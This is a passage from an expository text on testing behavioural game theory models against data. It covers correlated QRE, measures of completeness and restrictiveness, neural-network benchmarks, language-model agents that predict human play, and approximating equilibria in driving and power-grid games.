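In October 2026, a more flexible model achieved a closer fit to the same twelve games. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, start from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player their part of it. The combination's distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Zhao and colleagues allow small gains. If ρ is the joint distribution of actions, then for every player *i*, recommended action *a* and alternative *a*′ they require

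$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\rho(a,a_{-i})\,[u_i(a',a_{-i})-u_i(a,a_{-i})]\le\gamma_{i,a}$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions and the slack $\gamma_{i,a}$ is a parameter. Many distributions satisfy these conditions, so the model selects the one closest to uniform, which is always unique. With zero slack it is a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack it is uniform play.

They measured Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed joint frequencies and fitted every model separately to each game, including λ in QRE.

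| Model | Parameters per game | Mean divergence | Games with a better fit than QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | 1 | 0.0093 | |
| Correlated QRE, one slack | 1 | 0.0072 | 6 of 12 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 | 8 of 12 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per player and action | 4 | 0.0040 | 9 of 12 |

The full model reduces the mean divergence by 57%, but it has four parameters for each game, and a 2×2 game supplies only three independent joint frequencies. The one-slack version, with one parameter per game, reduces the divergence by 0.0021, which is 40% of the full model's reduction. It fits five of the twelve games worse than QRE and one equally well. Even the full model cannot fit all data closely. In the third game its divergence is 0.026, compared with 0.0002 for QRE.

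The main theoretical difference from QRE is that players' actions may be correlated, but correlation seems to explain almost none of the gain. QRE's divergence was largest in games 1, 7, 8 and 10, which account for 80% of its total. For these games, the divergence of the best-fitting QRE can be calculated from Selten and Chmura's published shares of U and L, assuming the two roles choose independently. The results match Zhao and colleagues' figures to within 0.0002, so QRE's errors in these games come from the separate shares rather than from any link between the players' choices.

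A QRE with a separate λ for each role would be a fairer rival to the models with several slacks. In game 1, λ values of about 1 for row players and 6 for column players reproduce both shares exactly, which no version of correlated QRE does. Separate λ values would also remove nearly all of QRE's error in game 10, but only about half of it in games 7 and 8. In those two games, most column players chose L although R paid slightly more on average. No logit QRE can predict such a majority, and even the one-slack version of correlated QRE fits both games much better. Correlated QRE may therefore capture something real about behaviour in these games.

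The number of independent observations determines whether a penalty would cancel the advantage. The mean gain of 0.0053 per pair of choices outweighs the AIC penalty for three extra parameters if each game has more than about 570 independent pairs, and the BIC penalty if it has more than about 2,200. Each game has 4,800 or 9,600 pairs, but they come from only six or twelve groups whose members reacted to each other for 200 rounds.

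Zhao and colleagues resampled whole groups and found a 95% interval of 0.0008 to 0.0092 for the gain in fit. They refitted both models to each resample, so the more flexible model kept its advantage every time. All their comparisons measure fit to the data used for estimation. They rescale payoffs so that the largest possible gain from switching is 1 in every game, so an analyst could estimate one set of slacks from eleven games and score it on the twelfth. The slacks would need a rule for matching actions across games, but the analyst could then score QRE with a single λ in the same way.

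## Measuring the winner against flexible benchmarks and new games

A model can beat every rival and still predict poorly. Suppose model A correctly predicts 45% of players' actions and model B predicts 47%. With enough data, the comparison will clearly favour B. B is close to the best possible if no model could exceed 48% using the payoffs alone, but both models fall well short if 70% is achievable. The analyst therefore needs to know how predictable the behaviour is. The analyst also needs to know whether the model would have fitted just as well if people had behaved differently.

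### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define completeness as the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each *E* is an average prediction error on held-out choices. The naive rule is usually uniform random choice, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that any rule could reach with the same information. For individual choices, $E_{\text{best}}$ is well above zero because people facing the same game choose differently. With many choices per game, a lookup table, which predicts each choice from how other people played that game, estimates $E_{\text{best}}$ well. With few choices per game, a neural network such as GameNet can replace the table. The network's error is then an upper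 bound on $E_{\text{best}}$, since a better predictor may exist.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how well the Poisson cognitive hierarchy predicts which of three actions a player picks. In 175 games where the level-1 action has by far the highest average payoff, the model was wrong 28% of the time and the lookup table 27%, so the model was 97% complete. In 359 games without a strictly dominated action, the error rates were 49% and 41%, and completeness fell to 68%. A researcher who tested only the first set of games would conclude that the model had almost no room for improvement.

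Completeness also depends on what information the benchmark can use. If it could use each player's earlier choices as well as the payoffs, $E_{\text{best}}$ would probably fall, and the model would look less complete even though its predictions had not changed.

### Restrictiveness

A model flexible enough to fit anything would also score well on completeness. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore fit each model to invented data. If *f* is a randomly drawn set of choice frequencies and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a prediction from it, restrictiveness is

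$$r=\mathrm{E}_f\left[\frac{\min_\theta D(f,\theta)}{D(f,\text{naive})}\right]$$

A value of 0 means the model can fit any behaviour, and a value of 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than the naive rule does. On the real data, the same ratio equals one minus completeness.

The table shows this calculation for a quantal level-1 model in the running game, where λ is the only parameter. The log-likelihoods are for 100 players.

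| Choices of T, M and B | Uniform choice | Best-fitting level 1 | Perfect prediction | Share of improvement missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 52, 4 (real) | −109.9 | −84.2 | −83.0 | 4% |
| 20, 70, 10 (invented) | −109.9 | −97.1 | −80.2 | 57% |
| 60, 10, 30 (invented) | −109.9 | −109.3 | −89.8 | 97% |

The model is 96% complete on the real choices. The two invented data sets give a restrictiveness of 0.77, though a proper estimate needs many more such data sets. Analysts want a model like this, which fits what people did but fits the invented data badly.

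Fudenberg, Gao and Liang drew 100 invented data sets for 466 games with three actions each. They required only that a strictly dominated action get at most a third of the choices and a strictly dominant action at least a third. They measured completeness on 21,393 real choices.

| Model | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.915 |
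| Quantal level-1 | 1 | 73% | 0.930 |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 73% | 0.822 |

The cognitive hierarchy scores lower here than in the earlier study partly because the task is now to predict the whole distribution of choices, under a different loss function. Adding higher levels to quantal level-1 raised completeness by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the standard error, and made the model noticeably more flexible. Counting parameters would not fully capture these differences, because the two one-parameter models differ greatly in completeness and slightly in restrictiveness. For comparison, a three-parameter version of prospect theory, a model of choice between lotteries, was 95% complete on its own data but had a restrictiveness of only 0.29, so much of its success could be due to flexibility.

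Restrictiveness depends on how the analyst draws the invented data. Analysts who think some patterns are impossible should exclude them, because a model should not count as more restrictive for ruling out patterns that nobody expected.

### The study of 2,416 games

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected enough data to use a neural network as the benchmark. They generated 1,208 payoff tables with two actions per player and counted each player's side as a separate game, for a total of 2,416. On Prolific, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 games without feedback, making 93,460 decisions. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and one randomly drawn game paid a cent per point. Every game had at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, so the set excludes games like matching pennies.

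The benchmark network takes the eight payoffs and returns a probability for each action. It has three hidden layers of 300 units and roughly 180,000 adjustable weights. Zhu and colleagues fitted the network and the behavioural models to most of the games, scored them on the games left out, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the games. They averaged two versions of completeness, one based on mean squared error and one on $R^2$, and set the network's score to 100%.

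The network is a good benchmark because it achieved about 96% of the possible improvement over random choice. Its mean squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0875 for random choice. With about 39 choices per game, predicting every true probability exactly would still leave an error of about 0.004 from sampling alone.

Nash equilibrium was 24% complete, and that figure overstates its performance because it uses only $R^2$. Its mean squared error was 0.1625, almost twice that of random choice. The behavioural models did far better. All the models in the table below include quantal response and risk aversion, and all except level 1 also let players misjudge how precise others are. In this comparison, each model puts all players at the same level.

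| Model | Same parameters in every game | Own precision varies | Only beliefs about others' precision vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82% | 91% | | |
| Level 2 | 86% | 94% | 74% | 96% |
| Level 3 | 86.5% | 94% | 71.5% | 94% |
| QRE | 86% | 94% | 76.5% | 95% |

With fixed parameters, level 2, level 3 and QRE are practically tied. An analyst who compared only these three might have spent a lot of effort choosing one, even though they all shared a fault much larger than the differences between them.

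To find that fault, Zhu and colleagues kept the formulas but used a neural network to set λ, players' own precision, from each game's payoff table. A second network could set the precision that players attribute to their opponents. Letting players' own precision vary between games closed more than half of the gap to the benchmark for the level-2, level-3 and QRE models. A model that also let the mix of levels vary between games reached 97%.

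They conclude that the game affects people's ability to respond well to their beliefs more than it affects their ability to predict others. The evidence on predicting others is shaky. The models did worse when only beliefs varied than when everything was fixed, even though the flexible version can in principle reproduce the fixed one. This suggests that the networks overfitted or that the search for good weights failed, so these scores are weak evidence of how much beliefs matter.

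Letting the precision λ vary freely from game to game also makes the models much less restrictive. With two actions, a suitable λ can produce any share above one half for the action with the higher expected payoff. Testing the models on games left out of the fitting restricts them again, because the network has to predict λ from payoffs that were not used to fit it.

### What makes a game hard

Zhu and colleagues then regressed the estimated precision on features of the games. People were more precise when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They were less precise when equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when their own payoffs varied more, when their better action depended on the opponent's move, and when their own highest payoff exceeded the opponent's. Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity.

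In a preregistered follow-up, 1,008 new people played 500 new games and stated how sure they were of each choice. The index correlated at 0.23 with response times and 0.24 with uncertainty. People seem to find games with a higher index harder, but the index accounts for only about 5% of the variation in either measure. It explains a third of the variation in estimated precision, while the same kind of regression explains just 2% of the variation in beliefs about others' precision.

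Part of the index may reflect the scale of payoffs rather than difficulty. λ measures the response per point, and the scale differed widely between games. If people respond to relative payoffs, doubling every payoff halves λ without making the game harder. The highest payoff and the variance of payoffs both rise with the scale, and both predicted lower precision. Multiplying all the payoffs in some games by a constant would separate the two explanations.

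### Which test supports which claim

Held-out data can differ from the fitting data in several ways, and each kind of test supports a different claim. The table lists the tests from easiest to hardest.

| What is new | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Choices, by the same people in the same games | The model has not simply fitted noise |
| Players | It describes the population they came from |
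| Games of the same kind | It captures how behaviour changes with payoffs |
| Kinds of game | It captures something that does not depend on the format |
| Populations | It describes people more generally |

The completeness figures for games with three actions come from splitting choices at random, so the same games, and often the same people, appear in both the training and test data. A lookup table needs the same games in both because it cannot predict choices in a game missing from the training data. The figures therefore do not show how well a cognitive hierarchy model predicts choices in a new game.

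Zhu and colleagues' follow-up used new games and new players, but kept the same game generator, website and two-by-two format. When they fitted the models to the main data and scored them on the follow-up, level 2 with fixed parameters had a mean squared error of 0.0160, and letting precision and beliefs vary reduced it to 0.0102. The finding that precision varies therefore also holds on the new data. The size of the remaining gap between this model and the benchmark network is less certain, because the network's reported error and standard error are identical to those in the main study, which may be a copying mistake.

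When testing a model on a new population, the analyst should report whether the parameters stayed fixed. Refitting λ tests only the form of the model, while keeping the old value also tests whether that value fits the new population. The wide spread of the τ estimates reported earlier suggests that parameter values often will not transfer.

Researchers can also search for games in which a model should fail. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how Liang and Fudenberg trained an algorithm to predict where the level-1 model would do badly, generated new games of that kind and recruited people to play them. Level 1 predicted poorly in these games, but play followed regular patterns that another model explained better. In the original data, the researchers noticed that people seemed to avoid risk in games where a machine-learning model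 was right and level 1 was wrong. Adding risk aversion to level 1 closed the gap in accuracy between the two models, and the amended model later did well on new games too.

### Transfer between settings

A flexible model may lose its advantage when the setting changes. The clearest evidence comes from choices between lotteries, not from games. Liang reports that Andrews and colleagues trained models on one data set and tested them on another. Black-box algorithms beat economic models within a data set but did worse than them when the new data set contained different lotteries. Liang adds that it is still unclear how broadly this result applies.

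The difference can be larger in games. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark network accepts exactly eight payoffs, so unlike QRE and level-k, it cannot make any prediction for a game with three actions. A model that is 86% complete and applies to any finite game may be more useful to an analyst than one that is 100% complete but applies to only one format.

### Programs written by automated search

A newer approach searches over whole models instead of parameter values. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and keeps those that score well. Each program predicted a player's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and the search rewarded both accuracy and simplicity. The human data covered 129,087 choices by 411 people,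 most of whom played only one game. Each game lasted up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents.

On held-out sessions, the best program predicted people's moves significantly better than a behavioural learning model that remembers the last two rounds, and about as well as a recurrent neural network. Every other method easily beat Nash equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third.

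The programs are readable, unlike the neural network. The simplest program that scored nearly as well as the best one keeps a running value for each move, given what both players did in the previous round. It also tracks how often the opponent has played each move overall, and tends to repeat its own last move. A person who played this way would notice that an opponent favours rock, but would not separately predict what that opponent plays after paper.

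By the standards of the table above, this is mostly a test on new players in a single kind of game. Wang and colleagues refitted the parameters on part of the test data, so only the program's structure had to carry over. They also used test scores to choose the simplest good program, which makes that program's score slightly optimistic. The language model's training data may have included the analysis that the researchers who collected the human data published in 2024. Holding out sessions from that experiment cannot rule this out.

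### Samples of language-model agents

Language models can also predict play directly. In *General Social Agents* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper), Manning and Horton used the 11–20 game, which pays a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of runs, whereas people spread their choices widely. Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions describing different depths of reasoning, then weighted them so that the mixture fit the choices of 108 students. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

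Agents can fit the data this well without reasoning about the game. Ten agents, each told to pick one fixed number, matched the students perfectly but failed when the rules changed. The reasoning agents, with the same weights, reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 in one published variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in another. Holding out some of the original 108 students would not have revealed the fixed-number agents' failure, because all the students played the same game.

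The published variants are still a weak test because they come from the same 2012 article as the original game, and GPT-4o's training text probably included that article. Manning and Horton therefore designed four new games and recorded the agents' choices before 955 people on Prolific played them. In every game, the reasoning agents' divergence was at least 53% lower than the uninstructed model's. Three of the games had a direct counterpart in the 2012 article, and in two of those the reasoning agents predicted the new players' choices better than the students' choices did. The students and the new players came from different populations, but the range of numbers and the bonus also differed, so the gap between the two groups can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

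For the largest test, they defined 883,320 games by varying the range, the bonus and the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the uninstructed model did, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. Because they drew the games at random, the result applies to the whole family. Nearly all of these games were new, so GPT-4o could not have memorised how people played them, though training on text about similar games may have helped.

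The rival models were weak, however. The cognitive hierarchy model was the original version, in which only level-0 players make mistakes. In the games with three actions, it was 44% complete, compared with 73% for quantal level-1. A quantal model would have been a fairer comparison. With three people per game, a lookup table is also useless, so nobody knows how much predictable variation the agents missed.

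The weights apply to GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models spotted their opponents' patterns sooner and won more often than people did. An analyst who gives the same instructions to a stronger model should expect different choices and needs to test the agents against people again.

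## Comparing models when an equilibrium cannot be computed

The model comparisons so far used games small enough to compute Nash equilibrium and QRE. In games with many players or many moves, researchers often leave equilibrium models out and compare a level-based model with weaker rivals, or with none.

Three studies used only level-k. Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, modelled pilots who do not always follow the advice of a collision-avoidance system. Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a power-grid operator facing an attacker who has taken over a generator. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, modelled highway drivers. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under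 Bounded Rationality*, instead fitted a version of Nash equilibrium to drivers at an intersection, and Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, used machine learning to approximate a QRE in traffic.

| Study | Data | Level-based models | Equilibrium models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Wolpert | Simulated mid-air encounters | Level-k | Omitted |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated attacks on a grid | Level-k | Omitted |
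| Albaba and Yildiz | 4,003 drivers on two US highways | Level-k | Omitted |
| Sarkar and Czarnecki | 43,765 decision points at a Canadian intersection | Levels 0 and 1 | Nash with errors fitted, QRE omitted |
| Pham and colleagues | Two large sets of driving scenarios | Level-k and a cognitive hierarchy | QRE approximated, Nash omitted |

### Why equilibrium models drop out

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. QRE is no easier in the worst case, because at a high λ it comes close to a Nash equilibrium. But many games are easy to solve, including all two-player zero-sum games of moderate size, so PPAD-completeness alone does not justify leaving out an equilibrium model.

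The size of the game is often the more immediate obstacle. Albaba and Yildiz's simulator puts up to 126 cars on one stretch of road. Each driver has seven actions: keep the same speed, accelerate gently, accelerate hard, brake gently, brake hard, move one lane left, or move one lane right. With 126 cars, there are 7¹²⁶, or about 10¹⁰⁶, combinations of actions in a single step. In the grid game, the operator has three moves and the attacker has 11, so 100 steps allow 33¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵², sequences of moves.

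Level-based models avoid most of this work because each level responds to a lower level whose behaviour is already fixed. The analyst can therefore treat the other players as part of the environment and solve a series of one-player problems. Albaba and Yildiz did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each level took about 20 hours on one computer. However, the computation required by the level-based method used for pilots grows with the number of decisions raised to the power *k*, so Lee and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning for the 100-step grid game.

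Estimating an equilibrium model requires solving the game again for each value of λ, because a change in λ changes everyone's behaviour. Pham and colleagues needed eight hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each λ, or 56 hours for seven values. Also trying seven values for each of two unknown payoff weights would have required 343 equilibria and 2,744 GPU-hours. In a level-k model whose players ignore each other's errors, the analyst can train each level once and then try any mix of levels. If the payoffs are unknown, however, the analyst has to retrain all the levels for every new set of weights.

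### Winning without a serious rival

If the analyst never runs the equilibrium model, a level-based model can fit best among the models compared even when the equilibrium model is true. Suppose 1,000 people play the running game according to QRE with λ = 0.1. A quantal level-2 model with every precision at 0.1 would fit better than uniform random choice by about 500 log units, which would look like overwhelming support to an analyst who compared only those two. But QRE would fit better than the level-2 model by about 20 log units.

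Albaba and Yildiz compared the level-k model only with random choice. For each driver and each traffic situation that the driver met at least three times, they tested whether the observed actions could have come from the model, and counted the model as successful if the test did not reject it. On one highway, the level-k model succeeded in 77% of situations and random choice in 34%. Random choice succeeded that often because a test on three observations has little power to reject a model. When they required five observations, the rates fell to 73% and 21%.

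The level-k model's margin over random choice also depended on how the program represented the road to the simulated drivers. When it sorted distances and speeds into three categories each, the model succeeded in only 40% of situations on that highway, six percentage points more than random choice. Albaba and Yildiz explained that, for a fair comparison, a rival model would need to give probabilities for the same set of actions. An equilibrium approximated in their own simulator would have done so.

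### When there are several equilibria

Even an analyst with unlimited computing power may not get a single prediction, because a game can have several equilibria. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. They crash if both go and lose a little time if both wait. In one Nash equilibrium the car on the right goes and the other waits, in another they do the reverse, and in a third both choose at random. Equilibrium theory does not assign probabilities to these equilibria, so the likelihood of the observed choices is undefined.

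QRE can have the same problem when λ is high. If the two cars have the same payoffs, the principal branch predicts that both go equally often. That prediction would fit badly in a town where everyone lets the car on the right go first, even though that custom is close to an equilibrium.

One remedy is to score the equilibrium that fits best. Suppose that in 100 encounters the car on the right goes first 60 times, the car on the left goes first 30 times, both wait eight times and both go twice. The best single equilibrium for all the encounters exactly matches 60 outcomes, while choosing the best equilibrium for each encounter matches 90.

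After adding an error term that gives every outcome a positive probability, the analyst can score the equilibrium model using the best-fitting equilibrium for each encounter. This score is an upper bound on what any rule for selecting equilibria could achieve. If a level-based model scores higher, no selection rule would let the equilibrium model match it with the same payoffs and error term. If the equilibrium model scores higher, that may be only because the analyst chose each equilibrium after seeing the outcome. Computing the bound also requires finding every equilibrium. Even deciding whether a two-player game has more than one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

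Sarkar and Czarnecki used a version of this remedy. They measured a driver's error as the payoff lost relative to the most favourable equilibrium:

$$\epsilon_i=\min_{a^*}\left[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i}^*)-u_i(a_i,a_{-i}^*)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the driver's observed action and $a^*$ ranges over the pure-strategy equilibria. At the junction above, going and waiting each belong to some equilibrium, so the error is zero whatever the driver does. Small errors are therefore weak evidence for equilibrium. The likelihood of held-out actions is a better test, because going and waiting would then have to share the probability.

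### Tests that do not require solving the game

Instead of computing an equilibrium, an analyst can plug the observed frequencies into the logit formula, as described earlier. *Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes* (2024) does this for drivers turning right on red, treating the probabilities of crossing and yielding as given. The method uses whichever equilibrium people reached, provided they all reached the same one. If the right-hand car goes first in half the towns and the left-hand car in the other half, the pooled frequencies would make it look as if drivers go or wait at random and often risk a crash.

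The plug-in method shows how people respond to each other's actual behaviour. It can't predict what they would do under new traffic rules, because there would be no frequencies to plug in. It also needs many observations of each situation. Albaba and Yildiz's model sorts distances and speeds into only three categories each but still distinguishes about 1.9 billion situations, most of which would have no data.

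An analyst can instead test a condition that every equilibrium must satisfy. In any Nash equilibrium, a player cannot expect to gain by always choosing one particular action instead. The condition also holds on average when different groups play different equilibria, as long as the analyst keeps each player's action paired with the actions of the people they faced.

In the running game, the real players earned an average of 36.7 points against the observed frequencies, while always choosing M would have earned 43.6. That gain of 6.9 points contradicts exact Nash equilibrium, and the calculation did not require finding one. In a logit QRE, the gain can be positive but must satisfy

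$$\text{gain}\le-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$$

because logit choice maximises expected payoff plus 1/λ times the sum on the right, including its minus sign. That sum is 0.83 here, so λ can be at most about 0.12, apart from sampling error. The maximum likelihood estimate of 0.06 satisfies this limit.

In games with many moves, the payoff from an action a player did not take is harder to calculate. If a driver had braked instead of accelerating, the drivers behind would have reacted, so replaying their recorded movements would give the wrong payoff. The analyst needs a model of how they would have responded.

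*An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) uses predictions that can allow several actions. With zero steps of what Kline calls unanchored reasoning, a player may choose anything. Each further step removes actions that are not best responses to any belief about opponents who reason one step less. In the running game, one step removes B and two steps leave only M. Every action played in a Nash equilibrium survives all the steps, so the choices of the 48% of players who chose T or B are inconsistent with every Nash equilibrium of the game.

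Kline used these sets to estimate how people reason and allowed the same person to use different rules in different games. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, the most common type, about 44% of subjects, used zero steps about 49% of the time and one step about 31% of the time. Kline's estimator assumes known payoffs and a single pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, so it does not solve the problem of multiple equilibria.

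These tests can reject an equilibrium model, but passing them is only weak support for it. For example, a level-1 player who chooses T in the running game also passes the one-step test. The tests don't assign a probability to each action, so the analyst cannot compare their results directly with the likelihood of a level-based model.

### Approximating an equilibrium by learning

To get those probabilities in a large game, the analyst can train all the players together until their behaviour is close to an equilibrium. Pham and colleagues trained simulated drivers with reinforcement learning that rewards both high payoffs and some randomness, so that each driver's ideal policy is a logit response to the others. They scored each model by the bits per action needed to encode recorded human driving. Fewer bits mean a better prediction.

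| Model | Bits per action |
|---|---|
| Approximate QRE | 2.83 |
| Diffusion model, not based on game theory | 2.87 |
| Level-k | 2.94 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 2.98 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash | 3.44 |

QRE's lead of 0.11 bits over level-k is small, equivalent to giving people's actions about 8% more probability on average. Changing how the researchers smoothed simulated paths into probabilities moved the scores by up to 0.15 bits, although it hardly changed the ranking. The approximate QRE trained for 576 GPU-hours (72 hours on eight GPUs). The researchers describe the training budgets as matched but list only 72 GPU-hours for the level-k model, so some of QRE's lead may come from extra training.

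An analyst who uses an approximate equilibrium should report how far it is from a real one. The usual measure is the most that one player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here π is a policy and *V* its expected payoff. Pham and colleagues held the other drivers' policies fixed and trained one driver to exploit them. The average gain was 0.031, and 0.048 with a more thorough search. A search can miss the best deviation, so the largest possible gain may be higher. The gain is hard to interpret without the scale of payoffs, so it is better to report it as a share of the payoff range.

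This gain should be zero in a Nash equilibrium, but not in a QRE. For QRE, the analyst should measure how far each policy is from the logit response to its own expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues reported an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.023 between the two. This check relies on the program's learned payoffs, which may be wrong.

A model trained to approximate an equilibrium can predict the wrong choice probabilities even when players could gain very little by deviating from it. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and another takes 10.1, whatever other drivers do. A driver who always takes the slower route would save only 0.1 minutes by switching, but Nash equilibrium predicts that the driver always takes the faster one. If the approximate model then fits human data badly, the poor fit may be due to the training rather than the theory.

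Training error also makes it harder to estimate λ. The approximate QRE scored 2.85 bits at λ = 5, 2.81 at 10 and 2.88 at 15, while the main model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 across five training runs. One run at each λ can't reliably identify the best value when the differences are this small. Training may also reach different equilibria from different starting points, or fail to reach one. When Pham and colleagues added large random disturbances to the payoffs, the policies kept oscillating.

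An analyst with a trained level-k model can roughly check for an equilibrium by adding levels. If both players' policies stop changing from one level to the next, each is a best response to the other and they form a Nash equilibrium. In the grid simulations, a level-2 attacker did no better than a level-1 attacker, which Lee and colleagues took as a possible sign that the attackers were nearing equilibrium. But the operator still improved at level 2, so the pair had not reached it. In some games, such as the division game described earlier, the levels cycle forever.

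### Solving a smaller game

The remaining option is to simplify the game until the analyst can solve every model exactly. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimates a QRE for two roles, the vehicle changing lanes and the vehicle it affects, and checks it on ten random splits of the data. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) assumes that the car cutting in moves first and the other responds. The analyst can then compute the second driver's logit response and work backwards to the first driver's choice, without searching for a fixed point. But the assumed order of moves may be wrong, and it can remove equilibria that would exist if both drivers chose at once.

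Sarkar and Czarnecki modelled drivers who strategically choose manoeuvres, such as turning or waiting, but follow simple rules for their exact path and speed. This made the strategic part small enough to solve. They compared 25 models by fitting each to three quarters of the data and scoring it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times.

Nash equilibrium with quantal errors predicted better than all the level-0 and level-1 models in four of its five versions. The fifth version, in which drivers considered only one typical path for each manoeuvre, predicted worst of all 25 models. In the other four, drivers also considered random variations or extreme cases. Researchers who had tried only the single-path version would have concluded that the level-based models were better. Any result from a simplified game therefore needs checking under several plausible simplifications.

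Sarkar and Czarnecki also fixed the payoff weights instead of estimating them, giving half the weight to pedestrians and a quarter each to progress and to distance from other vehicles. Different weights could change the ranking. They did not test level 2 or QRE, so their result does not show that equilibrium models beat level-based models in general.

The grid game has 10¹⁵² sequences of moves but can be reduced to a much smaller problem. The attacker cannot see the operator's voltage setting but can work it out, because random changes in demand move the voltage that the attacker sees by less than 0.007, while one step of the operator's control moves it by 0.02. Payoffs at each step depend only on this setting, the attacker's move and that step's random demand. The setting has 11 possible values, so an analyst could start at the last step and work backwards, solving one game with three moves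 against 11 for each setting at each step. That makes 1,100 small games for each λ, which an ordinary computer can handle.

Lee and colleagues left out equilibrium models because they considered them computationally intractable in games of this type, but they could have included QRE as a rival for this particular game. They planned to collect human data through an online version played by students, researchers and power engineers. They expected people who had played each other before to play closer to equilibrium than level-k predicts, so a comparison that includes such players especially needs an equilibrium model.
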